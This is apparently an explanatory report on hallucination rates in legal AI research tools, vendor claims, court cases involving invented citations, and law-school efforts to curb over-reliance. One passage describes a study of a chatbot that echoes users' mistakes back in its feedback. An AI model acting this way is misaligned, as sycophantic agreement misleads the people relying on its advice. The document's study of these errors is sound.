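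The tools were Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Each searches a database for relevant documents, then has a language model write an answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as accurate only if it was correct and its sources supported it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no sources. They counted any other answer as a hallucination, even if every source it cited was real.

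Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and 18% incompletely, and it hallucinated on 17%. For Westlaw's tool, the figures were 42%, 25% and 33%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. Of the complete answers, about 21% from Lexis+ AI and 44% from Westlaw's tool contained a hallucination. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a database.

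Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool described several decisions, including one by the Supreme Court, as holding the opposite of what they held. Lexis+ AI presented an overturned precedent as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. A lawyer who clicked on that citation would have found a real case on the right subject and had to read it to discover the problem.

The audit can't show how often the tools were wrong in everyday use, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions. They wanted to test whether the vendors had solved hallucination, as some claimed.

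### What the vendors claimed

A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Casetext, which developed CoCounsel before Thomson Reuters bought the company, advertised that CoCounsel "does not make up facts". Magesh and colleagues found that no vendor had published evidence for such claims.

The first version of the audit tested Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI but not its Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters objected that this was the wrong product for the questions, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). Stanford replied that the company had refused several requests for access to the Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters then provided access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

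Thomson Reuters responded that its own tests found the Westlaw tool about 90% accurate, and suggested that the researchers had asked kinds of questions that customers rarely ask. Both figures could be right, since easier questions would produce fewer errors. But LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cites a complaint that the vendors hadn't published their internal data, so outsiders couldn't check how representative the company's questions were.

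LexisNexis also told Artificial Lawyer that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate and that it had upgraded the product in late April. It still used the audit in its marketing, announcing that Lexis+ AI gave accurate responses at more than three times the rate of a Thomson Reuters product. That ratio is consistent with the results for Ask Practical Law AI, but Lexis+ AI was accurate about one and a half times as often as Westlaw's tool.

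### How far error rates have fallen

There is no known independent test of the current Lexis and Westlaw products on comparable questions. An October 2025 test by Vals AI came fairly close. It found that AI tools equaled or exceeded lawyers' accuracy in legal research (LawSites, 2025), but the only AI tools it tested on its 200 questions were ChatGPT and three smaller legal products (Legal IT Insider, *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*).

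LexisNexis withdrew from an earlier Vals test, saying that a product upgrade had made the results out of date (Artificial Lawyer, *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025). Vendors upgrade these products so often that the same objection would apply to almost any test.

The old figures are still cited. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) states in the present tense that legal research systems hallucinate at a rate of 17% to 33%. LLRX, by contrast, notes that the audit did not cover CoCounsel or Protégé. A lawyer who assumes that a third of Westlaw's AI answers are still wrong may now trust the tool too little.

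General-purpose models have improved most at not inventing sources. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT and checked over 8,000 case citations. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were invented or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

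The newest models do much better on a similar test. *NitiBench+* (2026) asked models questions about Thai law and checked whether the sections they cited from memory existed. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of the 4,940 sections it cited, and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. Some small models invented around a fifth of the sections they cited. A country's statutes are shorter and better organized than American case law, so the best models may do worse on cases.

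It is less clear how often AI tools now misdescribe real sources. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight retrieval systems built for research on European data protection law and a national civil code. The share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim ranged from 8% to 48%. The system with the fewest errors overall used GPT-5. On data protection law, only 1.5% of its claims were faulty, but its answers contained about 18 claims on average, so 20% of the answers had at least one fault.

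AI tools also have trouble recognizing when no suitable source is available. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested models on passages from American court opinions that were missing a cited case's holding. The models had to choose the right holding from a list or answer that none was right. When the right holding wasn't on the list, six generative models still chose one between 38% and 86% of the time. These were mostly cheap models running at low reasoning settings, so the strongest models may do better.

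A single figure for the improvement would be misleading. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) found that tests of legal AI come out slowly and that each measures a different task. The best models have gone from inventing about one citation in four to inventing almost none, but the tests used different legal material. No comparable series of results exists for misdescribed cases, which made up many of the errors found in the Stanford audit.

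None of these rates apply to OpenEvidence, which draws on medical literature. A test of OpenEvidence would need to grade separately whether each answer is right and whether the cited study supports it. A multiple-choice medical exam would measure only whether the answers are right.

### When checking is worth the cost

Checking pays when

chance of error × loss from an error > cost of checking

Suppose a lawyer needs ten minutes, at a cost of $50, to open a case and read the relevant part. If a wrong citation goes into a brief, the fine, extra work and damage to the lawyer's reputation come to $20,000. If it goes only into rough notes for a colleague, the loss is $500. These figures are invented, and Demir knows of no measured estimate of how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary check.

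| Where the citation goes | Expected loss if 5% are wrong | Expected loss if 0.5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Court brief | $1,000 | $100 |
| Rough notes | $25 | $2.50 |

The lawyer should check the citation in the brief whichever tool produced it, even though the second tool makes a tenth as many errors as the first. That check is worth ten minutes unless fewer than one citation in 400 is wrong. A citation in the notes isn't worth checking, whichever tool produced it.

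The rule assumes that a check always finds the error. If it finds only some errors, it prevents only that share of the expected loss. With the more accurate tool, a $50 check of the brief is worthwhile only if it catches more than half the errors.

A brief also contains many citations. If mistakes are independent, a brief with 30 citations has about a 14% chance of at least one mistake when the error rate is 0.5% per citation, and about a 79% chance when it is 5%.

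*NitiBench+* found a rate of about one in 5,000 for Claude Fable 5.2, so the expected loss from an invented citation in the brief would be $4. That justifies spending 30 seconds, or $2.50, to confirm that the source exists, but not ten minutes to read it. The lawyer would still have to read the case to find out whether the AI had described it correctly, and wrong descriptions are probably more common than invented citations.

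Mike Dahn, who runs product management at Westlaw, took a stricter view in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), writing that even with an error rate of 1%, "100% of answers need to be checked". This is right for the brief, where the expected loss would be $200, but too strict for the notes, where it would be $5. Dahn also argued that errors do little harm if lawyers follow sound research practices. That is reasonable advice, but it leaves customers to catch the product's mistakes.

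The rule also helps distinguish misplaced trust from time pressure, which can lead to the same kind of mistake in a brief. A lawyer who believes that 0.1% of citations are wrong, when 5% are, would expect a loss of only $20 and skip a check that is worth $1,000. Another lawyer knows that the rate is 0.5%, which makes the check worth $100, but the brief is due in an hour and ten minutes of work on the argument is worth $150. This lawyer also skips the check, but without overrating the tool.

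Lawyers may also check too little because some of the harm falls on other people. Liu and colleagues note that when the person filing a document doesn't check its citations, opposing counsel, law clerks and judges have to do it. Courts therefore require lawyers to check, whether or not the lawyers think it's worth the effort.

### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. It generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). By 23 November 2026, it contained 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

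Of the 2,184 cases listed in mid-October, 1,492 came from the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026). Charlotin told Robert that coverage of the United States is better because court information is easier to get there. In June, Canada was second with 173 cases and Australia third with 74, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The barrister Matthew Lee's separate British list had 100 cases by late October, including suspected ones (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026)).

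Most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). These people never had a student account with Lexis or Westlaw, so their cases can't be used to test the effects of professional training. Besides invented cases, the database includes real authorities cited for something they didn't support, which Demir counted in 933 of 2,203 matters.

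The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. He mainly credits better AI models and tools.

Some of the apparent fall may come from delays in finding cases. On 19 October, the database listed 1,264 cases from 2026. Five weeks later, it listed 1,273 for the first three quarters alone, so Charlotin must have added some cases from before October. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too.

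Charlotin doesn't think the total is large, "all things considered". AI use is widespread, and Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates used it at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. But the database can include only mistakes that a court noticed and wrote about, and a real case described wrongly is easier to miss than an invented one.

### Two recent cases

In April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in briefs that a lawyer's office had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel (*United States v. Farris*). LLRX reports that the briefs cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading legal arguments. The lawyer had relied on staff, rather than another lawyer, to supervise the AI's work. The court held that attorneys must verify their citations whatever tools they use, and that citing real cases didn't excuse him.

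LLRX doesn't give the lawyer's years in practice, but he is very unlikely to have used CoCounsel as a student. Thomson Reuters made it generally available to law schools in January 2025, and his office seems to have used it after August of that year. He would have had to graduate, qualify and take charge of a federal appeal within months.

In the other case, a senior prosecutor in England cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI response during an internet search, according to a report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

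Her title suggests some experience but doesn't show when she qualified. Either way, the tool was not a legal product that a vendor had given her as a student. A search engine may show users an AI answer they didn't ask for.

### Could training explain the mistakes?

American law students first got Lexis+ AI in autumn 2023, so lawyers who graduated earlier can't have formed a habit of using it in law school. When one of them files a document containing an AI tool's mistake, free student access to that tool isn't the cause. Such access could still make the problem worse among newer lawyers, but two well-publicized cases aren't enough to show whether it does.

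The whole database could help if somebody added the year each lawyer qualified. Suppose 800 of its cases involved lawyers, 80 of whom had qualified since 2024. That 10% would mean little without knowing what share of AI-assisted filings recent graduates had worked on. They would be no more error-prone than other lawyers if that share were also 10%. If it were 5%, their error rate would be about twice as high as other lawyers', though inexperience could explain that as easily as free access.

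Court records also don't show junior lawyers' mistakes clearly. An associate may copy a wrong answer into a draft, but the judge criticizes the partner who signed the brief. A partner may also catch the mistake before filing, so it never appears in the record. The researcher would need to know who used the tool as well as who signed.

Lawyers often give a simpler explanation. Liu and colleagues cite three cases in which lawyers said they hadn't had time to check AI-generated citations carefully. This may be true, but it may also sound better to a judge than admitting they hadn't thought checking was necessary. People representing themselves often don't know that AI can invent cases, and most can't look them up in a commercial database.

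Even before generative AI, some lawyers evidently filed documents without checking the citations properly. Liu and colleagues found a 2009 court order that discussed a made-up citation, and their automated checker found several errors in briefs written before language models were in use. AI does, however, make it much easier to produce a convincing false citation.

### When the AI shares the database's name

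The lawyer in *Farris* almost certainly didn't train on CoCounsel, but he may have trained on Westlaw. If he had learned from years of searching that Westlaw returned real cases, he might have expected its AI to do the same. Lee and See call this low functional specificity.

Some of that trust would be justified, because a tool that searches Westlaw draws on better material than one that answers without searching. But the database's track record is evidence only about the search, and the language model can still misread the results.

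In the Stanford audit, 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers involved faulty reasoning and 20% involved poor retrieval, compared with 28% and 47% for Lexis+ AI. An answer could have more than one cause of error, and outsiders couldn't see exactly what happened inside the tools. Still, Westlaw's tool often seems to have found useful documents and then described them wrongly, so users with good reason to trust the database could still have been misled by the answer.

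Vendors encourage people to connect the reliability of legal AI tools with the reliability of their sources. Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations "by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". LexisNexis promised that Lexis+ AI based its answers on authoritative resources that lawyers could rely on "with confidence".

A product's name may also affect whether lawyers check its answers. Dahn wrote that Thomson Reuters put "AI" in the name of AI-Assisted Research to encourage lawyers to check primary sources. If the word has that effect, LexisNexis removed a small warning when it renamed Lexis+ AI as Lexis+ with Protégé. But LexisNexis still describes the product as legal AI, so most lawyers probably know it uses AI.

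Before AI-Assisted Research was released, lawyers told Thomson Reuters that they would never trust answers they knew came from AI, according to Dahn, but this was only a prediction. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings in *Mercante v. Tarzia* whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them, Demir reports. Others do check: a public defender quoted in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had learned from reading the cases that the Westlaw and Lexis AI tools often cite ones that don't support their answers, and gave an example about Missouri's insanity defense.

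None of this evidence directly tests whether trust in a database carries over to its AI. The Stanford audit graded the tools' answers without observing how lawyers used them, and the experiments on wrong advice didn't compare a familiar research service with an unfamiliar one.

Researchers could test whether early use of a tool has a lasting effect on trust by giving lawyers identical AI answers, some of them wrong, on a page that looked like either Westlaw or an unknown company's product. Suppose lawyers who trained mainly on Westlaw accepted 50% of the wrong answers on the Westlaw page and 30% on the other, while those who trained mainly on Lexis accepted 40% and 30%. The Westlaw page would have raised acceptance by 20 percentage points in the first group and 10 in the second. That 10-point difference would be consistent with a lasting effect of early use, but only if the two groups had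 used Westlaw about equally since law school.

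## Tests of teaching and rules meant to correct trust

A law school that worries about its students' trust in AI could stop vendors' rewards, teach students to find a tool's mistakes, choose a tool that makes users think before they accept an answer, or take the tool away. Taking the tool away differs from stopping rewards because students who lose their Lexis accounts, rather than just their LexisNexis points, may turn to a general chatbot. No known study has followed the effects of any of these remedies from law school into legal practice.

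### The medical students' scorecard

In 2007, the American Medical Student Association (AMSA) began publicly comparing medical schools' policies on drug and device companies. At first it reported only whether a school had a policy. From 2008 it graded 11 areas of policy, and the share of schools with an A rose from 4.7% that year to 25.9% in 2013, according to Carlat, Fagrelius and colleagues' *The updated AMSA scorecard of conflict-of-interest policies* (2016). A school that didn't send in its policies got an automatic F, so some of the improvement may have come from more schools sending them in.

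Carlat and colleagues helped to revise the scorecard for 2014. The new version gave each school 1 to 3 points in each of 14 areas and converted the total to a score out of 100:

score = 2 × total points + 16

A school needed 35 of the 42 points for an A, which it could get with full marks in ten areas, 2 points in another and the minimum in three. If those three were gifts, meals and visits from drug companies' sales representatives, the school could earn an A without effectively restricting any of them.

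The table gives the share of 160 schools with full marks in some of the areas.

| Policy area | Schools with full marks, 2014 |
|---|---|
| Enforcement | 79% |
| Gifts | 49% |
| Rules that also cover affiliated sites and volunteer teachers | 31% |
| Teaching about conflicts of interest | 21% |
| Meals | 15% |
| Visits from drug sales representatives | 6% |
| Industry money for doctors' continuing education | 3% |

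Many schools banned gifts but let companies pay for some meals. Most also had weaker rules, or none, for affiliated sites, so a student could move from a campus that restricted gifts to a community clinic that didn't. Some students encounter drug marketing before medical school. In a 2017 survey of 911 people about to start medical school, 71% had received gifts, snacks or samples from drug companies or seen someone else receive them, according to Bechoux, De Vleeschouwer and colleagues' *Conflict of interest policies at Belgian medical faculties* (2021).

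Researchers and campaigners copied the scorecard in Canada, Australia, France and Germany. After the first French ranking, the country's medical and dental deans adopted an ethical charter. In Belgium, Bechoux and colleagues graded ten faculties on a 30-point scale. The best scored 3, six scored 0, and half the deans refused to take part.

Bechoux and colleagues credit AMSA with much of the American improvement. However, the Association of American Medical Colleges also recommended strict rules in 2008, so some schools might have changed without AMSA's grades. The scorecard graded written policies, and the surveys by Yeh and colleagues found only weak evidence that stricter policies meant fewer gifts.

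### What a law school could restrict

A law school could ban points and prizes for using a product, require student representatives to disclose what a vendor pays them, and stop them from handing out rewards to classmates. It could also refuse contracts that keep out a vendor's rivals. A ban on rewards would change less for engineering students, because companies such as Autodesk and MathWorks mainly offer the software itself. A rule letting these students complete assignments in any suitable program might be more useful.

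No law or engineering school is known to have adopted such a policy. The University of Chicago's limits on laptops and phones restrict when first-year law students can use AI, but not what vendors can give them.

Some law librarians have set their own rules about vendor gifts. In 2009, one who taught legal research got rid of the vendor-branded mugs in his office, took no free items from that year's meeting of the American Association of Law Libraries, and urged colleagues to do the same. At least one other librarian had also gone home without any free items. The association refused West's sponsorship money that year because the company wouldn't disclose its prices, not because of its gifts.

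A rule on rewards could also stop students from attending useful training. LexisNexis gives points for lessons as well as for research, and a school that banned both might have to offer its own incentive to attend, such as course credit. Banning only the points for research would avoid this problem, but the company could still reward students for learning its product.

### Lessons about AI

Teaching students how AI fails could make them better at rejecting its mistakes, or just more suspicious of all its output. Researchers have to measure how students treat both good and bad output to tell these effects apart.

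In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. In it, 76 pupils learned how language models produce text and why they go wrong, and practiced improving prompts. Two days later, these pupils and 40 others who hadn't attended used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, and nobody told the pupils this.

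| Suggested prompt | Accepted by pupils from the workshop | Accepted by other pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Missing information | 51.5% | 66.7% |

The workshop seems to have reduced acceptance of bad prompts more than good ones, but that difference could be due to chance, so the pupils may just have become warier of all suggestions. Their judgments of the chatbot's answers depended more on whether the prompt had been complete, which is better evidence that they became more selective. They also asked follow-up questions after 59.2% of the incomplete prompts they accepted, compared with 27.9% for the other pupils.

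If the differences in the table are real, the workshop's value depends on how often the suggestions are bad. If 50 of 100 suggestions were bad, the workshop would lead pupils to avoid about eight bad ones and reject about two good ones. If only five were bad, pupils would avoid fewer than one bad suggestion and reject between four and five good ones. General caution becomes less useful as AI improves, unless the remaining mistakes are very costly.

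The school assigned whole classes to the workshop, so the groups may have differed beforehand, and 14-year-olds may not respond to lessons as law students do. Clerc and colleagues also cite Puppart and Aru (2025), who found that a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance. Haritz and colleagues cite research in which AI literacy tended to lower people's trust in systems whose workings they couldn't see, which is an improvement only if people trusted those systems too much before.

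Teaching people about AI can also improve the advice it gives them. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied a chatbot that tended to repeat users' mistakes back to them, and found that its feedback and the users' final work were worse when it did. Training users in AI and prompting reduced how much the chatbot directly copied their wrong answers, but their mistakes still affected its advice. A student who tells an AI what they think a case decided therefore shouldn't treat its agreement as a second opinion.

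Few studies check what students remember weeks after instruction. In a randomized trial in a programming course, *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) gave students brief instruction in week 8 and tested them again in week 13, on paper and without AI. But the instruction was about writing prompts that help with learning, so even a lasting effect wouldn't show that students had become better at rejecting wrong answers.

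### Practice with known mistakes

Seeing a tool fail might change behavior more than hearing that it can. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students and found that those who had come across several invented citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had come across none. But students find invented citations by checking, so careful students would report more of them even if seeing them had not changed their behavior. If 5% of a tool's citations are invented, a student who checks 60 will find three on average, while one who checks ten will probably find none.

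In experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback made students less likely to follow an always-wrong advisor. These experiments are better evidence because the researchers controlled the feedback. No known trial has given law students practice with planted errors and tested them months later.

A teacher could prepare 50 AI answers about real cases, some of them wrong, and have students decide which to accept before seeing the corrections. If half are wrong, students get plenty of practice at spotting errors but may become far too suspicious of a tool that is wrong once in 50 answers. The teacher could tell them that the exercise contains more mistakes than the tool usually makes, and grade them on the right answers they reject as well as the wrong ones they accept.

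### Several tools, and who teaches them

Students with several AI tools can compare their answers. Suppose two tools are each right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on about 68 questions and be right on 64 of those, or 94%. On the other 32, the disagreement gives the student a reason to look more closely. But if both tools get the same 20 questions wrong, they will agree on all 100, and comparing them won't expose any of the mistakes.

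Real tools probably share some errors but not all. Harvey and Legora can use the same underlying models, and two tools may also retrieve the same misleading document. Students therefore still have to open the case when tools agree on something important. No known study has tested whether comparing tools teaches students to catch more errors than using one tool does. Researchers could test this at King's College London, where law students have access to four AI tools.

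Librarians are well placed to run these classes because they teach rival products and don't sell any. In *Who is Shaping Technological Competence in ABA-Accredited Law Schools?*, De Perio Wittman and Brown describe law librarians teaching students to judge the accuracy and authority of what they find. Librarians also investigate products and negotiate contracts, so they may know about a tool's limits before students get it. De Perio Wittman and Brown argue for giving librarians a larger role but don't test whether students taught by librarians check AI answers better than students trained by vendors.

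The two kinds of training often overlap. De Perio Wittman and Brown report that Korin Munsterman worked with technology companies to teach skills such as billing and document automation at the University of North Texas at Dallas. In *GenAI In Legal Education* (2026), a guide for law teachers and students, Munsterman argues that students who form AI habits without instruction often undermine their own learning. She says one reviewer read parts of the manuscript as a product pitch, which she calls "a fair reading". She doesn't sell the tools she recommends, but teachers can be too enthusiastic about a product without being paid to promote it.

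Vendors can also use independent work in their marketing. vLex's press release *Ready for Primetime* (2025) promotes the results of its legal research tool, Vincent AI, in a university trial. It also cites a side-by-side test by law librarians.

### Prompts that slow users down

Changing the tool could help people who never take a class. Designers sometimes add a "cognitive forcing function", a step that makes users think before they can continue. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two such steps with 214 people. Participants reviewed AI plans for five writing tasks, along with drafts based on the plans. Three of the plans contained a planted mistake, such as a missing step.

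One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who answered the what-if questions accepted the most. Over-reliance did not differ significantly between any other two groups. The assumptions prompt was therefore not significantly better than no prompt, although Ghosh and colleagues conclude that it "most effectively reduced overreliance".

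A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, seems to contradict the first. People with the assumptions prompt had lower odds of judging drafts correctly than people with no prompt (odds ratio 0.45). But the same analysis also showed people doing better on faulty drafts than on sound ones, which is the opposite of the raw results. The analysis may have swapped the codes for correct and incorrect judgments, in which case it would support the prompt.

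The prompts didn't significantly increase overall reported workload, though one interviewee said the what-if questions "interrupted my thought process". People rated the two prompts together as the most helpful, but the combination didn't significantly reduce over-reliance, so users' opinions may be a poor guide to which prompts work. Each session lasted about an hour, and a lawyer who sees the same question ten times a day might soon click through it without thinking. No known study has tested whether the effect lasts over months of use.

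Other changes require less effort from the user. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations made people trust right and wrong suggestions alike, while sources helped them accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. Sources can still mislead, as Chanda and colleagues found with dermatology physicians. Wording such as "I'm not sure, but" can also reduce over-reliance, although the effect depends on the phrasing. Such wording would help most if it appeared mainly when the tool was likely to be wrong.

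### Trials of law students using AI

*AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) found that GPT-4 improved law students' results on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), the first randomized trial of AI help with legal tasks, found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. Where quality improved, the least skilled students gained most.

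In a later trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) measured errors as well as quality. They gave 127 law students six assignments to complete with Vincent AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview or without AI. Vincent AI searches legal sources before it answers, while o1-preview was a general reasoning model. Quality improved on four of the six assignments, by 8% to 15% with Vincent AI and 10% to 28% with o1-preview, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025).

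The work done with Vincent AI contained 3 hallucinations, compared with 11 for o1-preview. If students used each tool for a third of the assignments, that is about one hallucination per 85 assignments with Vincent AI and one per 23 with o1-preview. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that students using Vincent AI had roughly the same hallucination rate as those without AI. vLex advertised that its tool hallucinated less than the students did, but with so few errors, one or two more could have changed that ranking. vLex and OpenAI gave participants free access but didn't fund the trial.

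Another trial, at the University of Minnesota, tested how students performed without AI after using it. About 100 upper-level students first wrote a memo summarizing the law in five sources on an unfamiliar subject, some using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and others working without AI. The memos written with AI were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Without AI, all the students then answered multiple-choice questions and wrote a second memo applying the law to a client's problem. Those who had used AI earlier did no worse on the questions than the other students and better on the second memo.

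Minnesota Law suggests that early access to AI strengthened students' independent reasoning. But students could consult their first memo while writing the second, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a post by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the study. Those who had used AI may have done better because they had better notes. Students took the multiple-choice test without notes, so it is a better measure of what they had learned, and it shows only that AI did no detectable harm.

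Finally, all the students used AI to revise their second memo. Weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse when their writers accepted damaging changes. This looks like over-reliance, though haste may explain some of it, since the students had only 20 minutes to revise.

In a reply to critics on Leiter Reports (*Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?*, 2026), one of the researchers acknowledged that the tasks were artificially structured. A partner doesn't usually supply all the sources and tell an associate when to use AI. Students who can use AI at any stage of a project may learn less than these students did.

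Trials outside law have had mixed results. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates who studied an unfamiliar topic with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and the gain lasted at least a week. The same paper describes a trial by Franco and colleagues in which 572 students studied Esperanto. ChatGPT made no significant difference to their exam results, with or without written guidance on using it to learn.

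### The case for free access

The best argument for free access is that students will use AI anyway. Without a legal tool, many would use a general chatbot, which produced more hallucinations than Vincent AI in the trial that tested it. That gap may be smaller now that the best general models rarely invent sources, but a tool that links to the cases still makes its answers easier to check.

Supervised practice is also safer than learning on a client's case. If a student cites an invented case in a class exercise, the teacher can explain the mistake and no client is harmed. Students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues trusted AI from the start, so keeping it out of law school may only postpone their first mistakes until they have clients.

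Access to AI does little good if students don't know how to use it. Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, randomly assigned 164 law students to take an exam with no AI, with optional AI, or with optional AI and about ten minutes of training. Training raised the share who used AI from 26% to 41%, and students who received it scored 0.27 grade points higher than those with access alone. The trial didn't measure how often students accepted the AI's mistakes, so the training may have made them more productive without making them more careful.

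A ban on free access could also widen the gap between rich and poor schools. Suppose a legal AI tool cost $100 per student a year. A school with 600 students would have to pay $60,000. A rich school could pay this and teach its students to use the tool, while students elsewhere would first use it at work. The loss could be greatest for weaker students, who gained most from GPT-4 in the 2024 trial.

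But vendors' offers don't always narrow that gap. Harvey started with schools such as Stanford, which could have paid more easily than most, while LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters opened their AI tools much more widely.

Most of these arguments support free accounts, but hardly any support points and prizes. Students would have just as much chance to practice without the gift cards, and LexisNexis would still have a commercial reason to provide the accounts.
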